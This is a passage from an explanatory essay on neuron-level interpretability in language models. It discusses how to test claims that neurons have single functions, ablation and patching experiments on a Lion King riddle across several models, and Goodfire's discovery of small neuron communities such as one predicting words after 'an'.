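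Neurons are also only part of the model. Before the essay appeared, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that MLPs were already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expected attention and the residual stream to need different tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, also did not accept the essay's conclusions and responded with a parable.

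### What would count against the claim

The judges in the audits knew what they hoped to find. In a blind test, they would see a neuron's passages without knowing where they came from, and some of the "neurons" would be fakes, each made by combining the passages of two unrelated neurons. If the judges found one job in many of the fakes, their standard would be too loose. The results would also give a way to correct the audit:

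observed share = p + (1 − p) × q

Here p is the true share of neurons with one job, and q is the chance that the judges see one job in a mixed neuron. This assumes that they always recognise a clean neuron. With an observed share of 90%, p would be 75% if q were 0.6, but only 50% if q were 0.8. The fake mixed neurons would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the estimate of q would be too low.

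Predicting new activations is a stronger test, because a description that fits old passages may fail on new ones. Tigges and colleagues have done some of this. Given a neuron's description, a model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, and could also predict activations token by token. When they replaced an ablated neuron's strong activations with the predictions, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

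These results are good evidence that the descriptions are accurate, but weaker evidence that each neuron has one job. Suppose that 90% of a neuron's strong passages are about Colorado and 10% are about recipes. The description "Colorado" would match the Colorado passages, miss the recipes and correctly exclude nearly all random text. With equal numbers of active and random passages, its accuracy would be about (90% + 100%) / 2 = 95%. A neuron with an unrelated second job could therefore match the reported average. A description that mentioned both subjects would score even higher.

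Random text also makes the test easier than ordinary use. Suppose one passage in 100 activates the neuron, and a description is right for 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Using the description to find activating passages among 10,000 would give 95 correct choices and 495 wrong ones, so only 16% of the choices would be right. Adding near misses, such as passages about Utah, and reporting recall separately would make the test stricter.

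Results also vary with the model and the labeller. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a similar test in which GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 random neurons, then used each label to predict whether each of 20 new passages activated the neuron, as half of them did. For a model built to have sparse neurons, the predictions were right 87% of the time. The paper describes this as 43% better than an ordinary model of similar ability, which implies about 61% for the ordinary model, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The ordinary model's neurons may have had several jobs, or GPT-4o-mini may have described them badly.

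Even perfect descriptions would not show that neurons are special. That requires comparing them with random directions, each a mixture of many neurons with randomly chosen weights. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of modes. The essay's 90% figure needs the same control, with the same tools and the same blind judges. If they found one job in 30% of random directions, neurons would have a clear advantage, but if they found one in 80%, the audit would mostly show that AI tools are good at finding a common theme. The higher result is a real possibility, because in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, partly random SAEs scored almost as well on interpretability as fully trained ones.

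inneratom-ai announces a labelling study that will test the 90% claim. The result will depend heavily on what counts as one job, so it would help if both sides agreed on that, and on how to treat weak activations, before anyone saw the neurons.

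## How much of a neuron group is needed: the Lion King riddle

Even if most neurons had one job, a single neuron would rarely explain an answer by itself, so Cammarata's essay includes a demonstration with a group. Given a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of the film *The Lion King*, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar", the villain. When Cammarata removes a "Lion King" group of 18 neurons, taken from an attribution graph, the model answers "Simba", the hero. Yavuz (2026) reports in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that the probability of "Scar" is 0.24 without the group and 0.91 without 18 random neurons from the same layers.

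The riddle takes two steps, and "Simba" is the answer to the first. Llama also gave the first step's answer in the Dallas circuit, when steering one neuron changed its output from "Austin" to "Texas".

The demonstration is good evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't show whether the model needs all 18 neurons, whether a different set would have the same effect, or whether the group affects the model's answers to other questions. Yavuz, an engineer at a Turkish software company, adds that the essay doesn't report how Cammarata chose the size of the group or how he removed it. Qwen3-32B was too large for Yavuz's hardware, so he investigated these questions in four smaller models, using groups he selected himself.

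### Testing every subset

Yavuz uses attribution to estimate each neuron's effect, then measures the real effects of the most promising neurons. Each group has 12 neurons: the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. He changes them only at the last token of the prompt.

Each of the 12 neurons can be changed or left alone, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible subsets. Yavuz tests all of them. (A group of 18 would have 262,144.) For each subset, he calculates

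relative effect = (margin before − margin after) / margin before

where the margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen alternative. Suppose "Scar" leads "Simba" by 5 logits. A subset that cuts the lead to 2 has a relative effect of 0.6, and a subset that puts "Simba" ahead by 1 has a relative effect of 1.2. Any value above 1 means the answer has flipped.

### Why random neurons are not enough

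In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The effects of zeroing each neuron separately added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing the whole group. Zeroing the group also cut the margin on reworded questions, and cut it by 24% on ten new questions. Most researchers would take this as evidence that the group helps the model recall capitals.

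Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with their values on other capital questions, and the margin stayed the same. The activations barely change from question to question. Their typical size is 2.53, and they typically differ from their average on the other questions by only 0.12.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.5 on one question and 2.6 on another, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the margin. Zeroing the neuron on the first question removes 1.0 from the margin, but setting it to its value on the second question changes the margin by only 0.04. The model relies on the neuron, but the neuron contributes almost the same amount whether the answer is Paris or Stockholm.

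One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, and still did when Yavuz swapped the two options, so it probably doesn't just favour the letter A or B. It might affect how sharply the model separates any two options, but the study doesn't establish what it does.

A random control rules out the possibility that removing any 12 neurons would do the same damage. It can't distinguish a group that carries the answer from a group the model needs for every question, because most random neurons do neither. Replacing the group's values with its values from another question keeps its general contribution and changes only what is particular to the question. This second control misses anything the questions have in common, so it is sensible to run both.

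The only control that Yavuz describes for the Lion King demonstration is the random one. General damage to Qwen3-32B's ability to combine two steps could also produce the new answer, "Simba", even though that answer is specific to the film. The small models often gave the intermediate answer to two-step questions without any intervention, for instance answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. The "Lion King" label is also open to question. The model still named a character from the film after losing these neurons, so they can't be its only source of information about the film.

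### From "Scar" to "Simba" in smaller models

The second study uses questions whose answers depend on an intermediate fact. Yavuz wrote 20 of them, including "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The three models he tested answered nearly all of the single steps correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. He kept the questions that a model got right with a margin of at least 1 logit, along with both of their steps.

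This time he used patching. He ran the model on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", recorded the activations of 12 neurons, and copied them into the run on the full question. If those neurons help represent which step the model has reached, the copied values should move the model back to the first step's answer, "Simba".

| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
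|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching the 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the Lion King answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Median size of the smallest flipping subset, all flipped questions | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |

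Yavuz also let the models write out their answers. They began with the intermediate answer in 9, 9 and 8 cases, for example writing "France" instead of "Paris" or "Spain" instead of "Spanish".

Patching typically raised the logit of the intermediate answer by 4.1 and lowered that of the correct answer by 3.7, so it pushed the models towards "Simba" as well as away from "Scar". Some of this was general disruption. When Yavuz copied the values from the matching first step, the median relative effect was between 1.52 and 1.89, depending on the model, but values from an unrelated two-step question still produced an effect between 0.85 and 0.92. Roughly half of the effect therefore didn't require the right intermediate answer, and Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons represent only that answer.

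### Small subsets and separate subsets

The full group was rarely necessary. One neuron was enough to flip the answer in several cases, and none of the questions that flipped needed more than eight. The effect generally grew smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons, without a sudden jump from adding a single essential neuron.

"Enough" has a narrower meaning here than it does for a circuit. Arora and colleagues ablated all but 200 neurons and tested whether those could still produce the right verb, whereas Yavuz changed only a few neurons and tested whether the model would then answer wrongly. Four neurons may be enough to disrupt the Lion King answer even if the model needs hundreds to produce it.

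The separate subsets are harder to interpret, because two sets of neurons that share no members and each flip the answer could be two mechanisms, a mechanism and its backup, or two parts of one sum. Suppose patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 logit. If the margin is 3.5, patching any four neurons flips the answer, so the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four. Only the model's confidence differs between the two cases, since the neurons do the same thing in both.

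Yavuz's results follow this pattern. Across the three models, 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4 had separate flipping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. He chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data and calls the analysis exploratory. However, we should expect some such relationship because the neurons' effects were close to additive.

The Lion King question itself gives little evidence that different sets of neurons are interchangeable. The smallest subsets that flip the answer have eight neurons in Llama and seven in Gemma, so any two within a group of 12 must overlap. In Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz checked four subsets of four neurons by having the model write its answer. All four produced "Simba", but all shared two neurons.

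Only 22 of the 2,112 neuron pairs had a joint effect that clearly differed from the sum of their separate effects. This is weak evidence against cases like Nanda's example in Hindustan Times, where a neuron for pointed objects is dangerous only in combination with one for socks. Yavuz's selection favours neurons that matter individually, so it would tend to miss such a pair.

### The same neurons on another question

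The 4,095 nonempty subsets kept almost the same order of effectiveness on reworded versions of a question, with rank correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. When Yavuz applied each group to a different question, copying the activations from that question's own first step, the median relative effect was only 0.09 to 0.18.

A group of neurons that flips "Scar" to "Simba" is therefore not where the model stores intermediate answers in general. Li and Subramani's results also suggest this, since most of the neurons in their circuits changed from one example to the next.

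These small experiments cover at most 11 questions per model, with one random control group per question, and leave out neurons at earlier tokens. The second study also used low-precision arithmetic that could shift a result by up to half a logit. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by their margins and didn't check that each one changed the written answer. Most importantly, he never tested the 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B, and he says his results don't refute the demonstration. A larger model may be more confident, in which case the subsets that flip its answer might overlap more.

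His advice applies at any scale. Anyone who reports that a neuron group changes an answer should also report the original margin, the sizes of the subsets that would have been enough, and the result of using values from other questions. Reporting the margin takes no extra work, and without it a reader can't tell whether the model strongly favored its original answer or only slightly.

### Backups and multiple explanations

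Other researchers had already found that one behaviour can have several valid explanations. Yavuz cites Méloux and colleagues, who trained small networks on toy tasks and listed every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. He also cites Chen and colleagues, who found sparse, faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models. In one of these circuits, no single edge was essential.

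Self-repair is a different problem, because the rest of the model behaves differently after an ablation. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are one example. Later layers can also compensate for an ablated one, which McGrath and colleagues call the "Hydra effect".

Yavuz found that subsets of the selected neurons had, on average, about 20% less effect than the sum of their members' separate effects. If these neurons could substitute for one another, their joint effect should exceed that sum, so there is little sign that they do. Neurons outside the group could still have compensated for them.

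Single facts may be harder to change than Yavuz's two-step answers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that researchers usually have to alter many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. They found that these neurons tend to represent something related to the fact, and conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but can still be interpreted. Small subsets may have been enough in Yavuz's case because of the type of mistake. A model that has worked out "Simba" on its way to "Scar" already has a plausible wrong answer, and a small change may make it answer "Simba" instead.

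### Neuron communities

Yavuz began with a question and looked for neurons that affected the answer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, by researchers at Goodfire and Imperial College London, instead began with ten million pieces of text. For each text, the researchers found the five neurons in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B with the highest attribution at the last token. They linked pairs of neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide this network into "communities" and kept those with at most 128 neurons.

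They tested each community on new text, either in all of its layers or in some of them, by measuring how far an ablation moved the model's predictions:

- **Necessity:** ablating the community's neurons in those layers must change the predictions substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7).
- **Sufficiency:** ablating all the other MLP neurons in those layers must change the predictions very little (at most 0.2). The researchers spare a few "always on" neurons, which matter for a large share of all texts.
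- **Layer necessity:** ablating the community and the other neurons together must change the predictions substantially. Otherwise the layers might be irrelevant to that text, and any group would pass the sufficiency test.

For 10.3% of the new texts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. For 3.3%, a single community passed in at least 12 of the model's 32 layers. Even communities of at most 16 neurons covered 6.7% of the texts.

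A community that passes in one layer accounts only for what that layer's MLP contributes, while attention and the other layers' MLPs work as usual, so the 10.3% figure is not the share of predictions that the researchers can fully explain. Each text also had many chances to pass, because the researchers tried different communities and combinations of layers. They checked for this in a smaller run by shuffling neurons between communities. The shuffled groups covered 2.91% of texts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. Some of that 2.91% may be genuine, since a shuffled group can still contain a neuron that produces most of the effect by itself.

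The communities mostly handle routine parts of language. A language model sorted them by function. Of the texts covered by the sorted communities, 31.3% involved common phrases such as "each other", and 2.9% involved retrieval and computation, the class that includes recalling facts. The method is therefore much better at explaining why "each" comes before "other" than at explaining an answer like "Scar". The researchers note that it may have missed some groups because the text contained too few examples of what those groups do, and that looking only at the last token excludes any mechanism that works across several positions.

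### Six neurons for "an"

The six-neuron community from the previous section makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. The researchers tested all 64 of its subsets on 100 texts, ablating nearly everything else in the MLPs of the community's six layers.

| Members removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
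| L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| All except L14:11888 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

L14:11888 produces most of the group's effect when it is the only member left, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. The researchers call this "redundant voting", meaning that the members push in the same direction and their combined push is more than is needed. A group can therefore be necessary even though none of its members is. Not every group is this redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

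How redundant a group looks also depends on the measure. KL divergence hardly changes while the right kind of word is still far more likely than the alternatives, so it can miss the loss of one neuron's contribution. Yavuz's logit margin would reflect that loss even if the prediction stayed the same. Measuring the "an" group by its margin would show whether the other neurons compensate for a missing one or the group was giving the prediction more support than it needed.

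### A third unit?

A neuron group isn't a circuit, because a circuit also includes the connections between its members. Yavuz says he doesn't recover the connections between his neurons. The links that define the communities show only that two neurons tend to matter on the same texts, not that one influences the other.

The "an" community can reasonably be called a unit of its own. Of the 20,339 texts on which the full community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". The researchers also checked 8,000 other texts ending in "an", selected regardless of whether the community passed on them, and its six neurons preserved the prediction on most of these. The community therefore has much of the consistency and specificity that Li and Subramani looked for and rarely found together.

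The case for the Lion King groups in the small models is weaker. Each group affects mainly one question, and which neurons count as enough depends on the margin and on which 12 Yavuz started with. The groups are useful for changing one answer, but there is no evidence that each works as a unit in the model. The case for the 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B might be stronger, but someone would have to test them on other riddles about the film and on riddles about other films.

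Even the "an" community has no exact boundary. Leaving out any one member would hardly have changed the results, and the clustering algorithm produces larger or smaller groups depending on a setting the researchers choose. At any one setting, it also assigns each neuron to only one group, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms.

The researchers expect some communities to be circuits, in which different neurons carry out successive steps. Others may just write repeatedly to one or two shared directions in the residual stream, which would make them more like a feature written by several layers. Ablating L5:3846 and measuring the activation of L14:11888 could show which description fits the "an" community. If the activation drops, the earlier neuron helps to drive the later one and the two belong to a circuit. If it stays the same, they probably contribute to the output separately.
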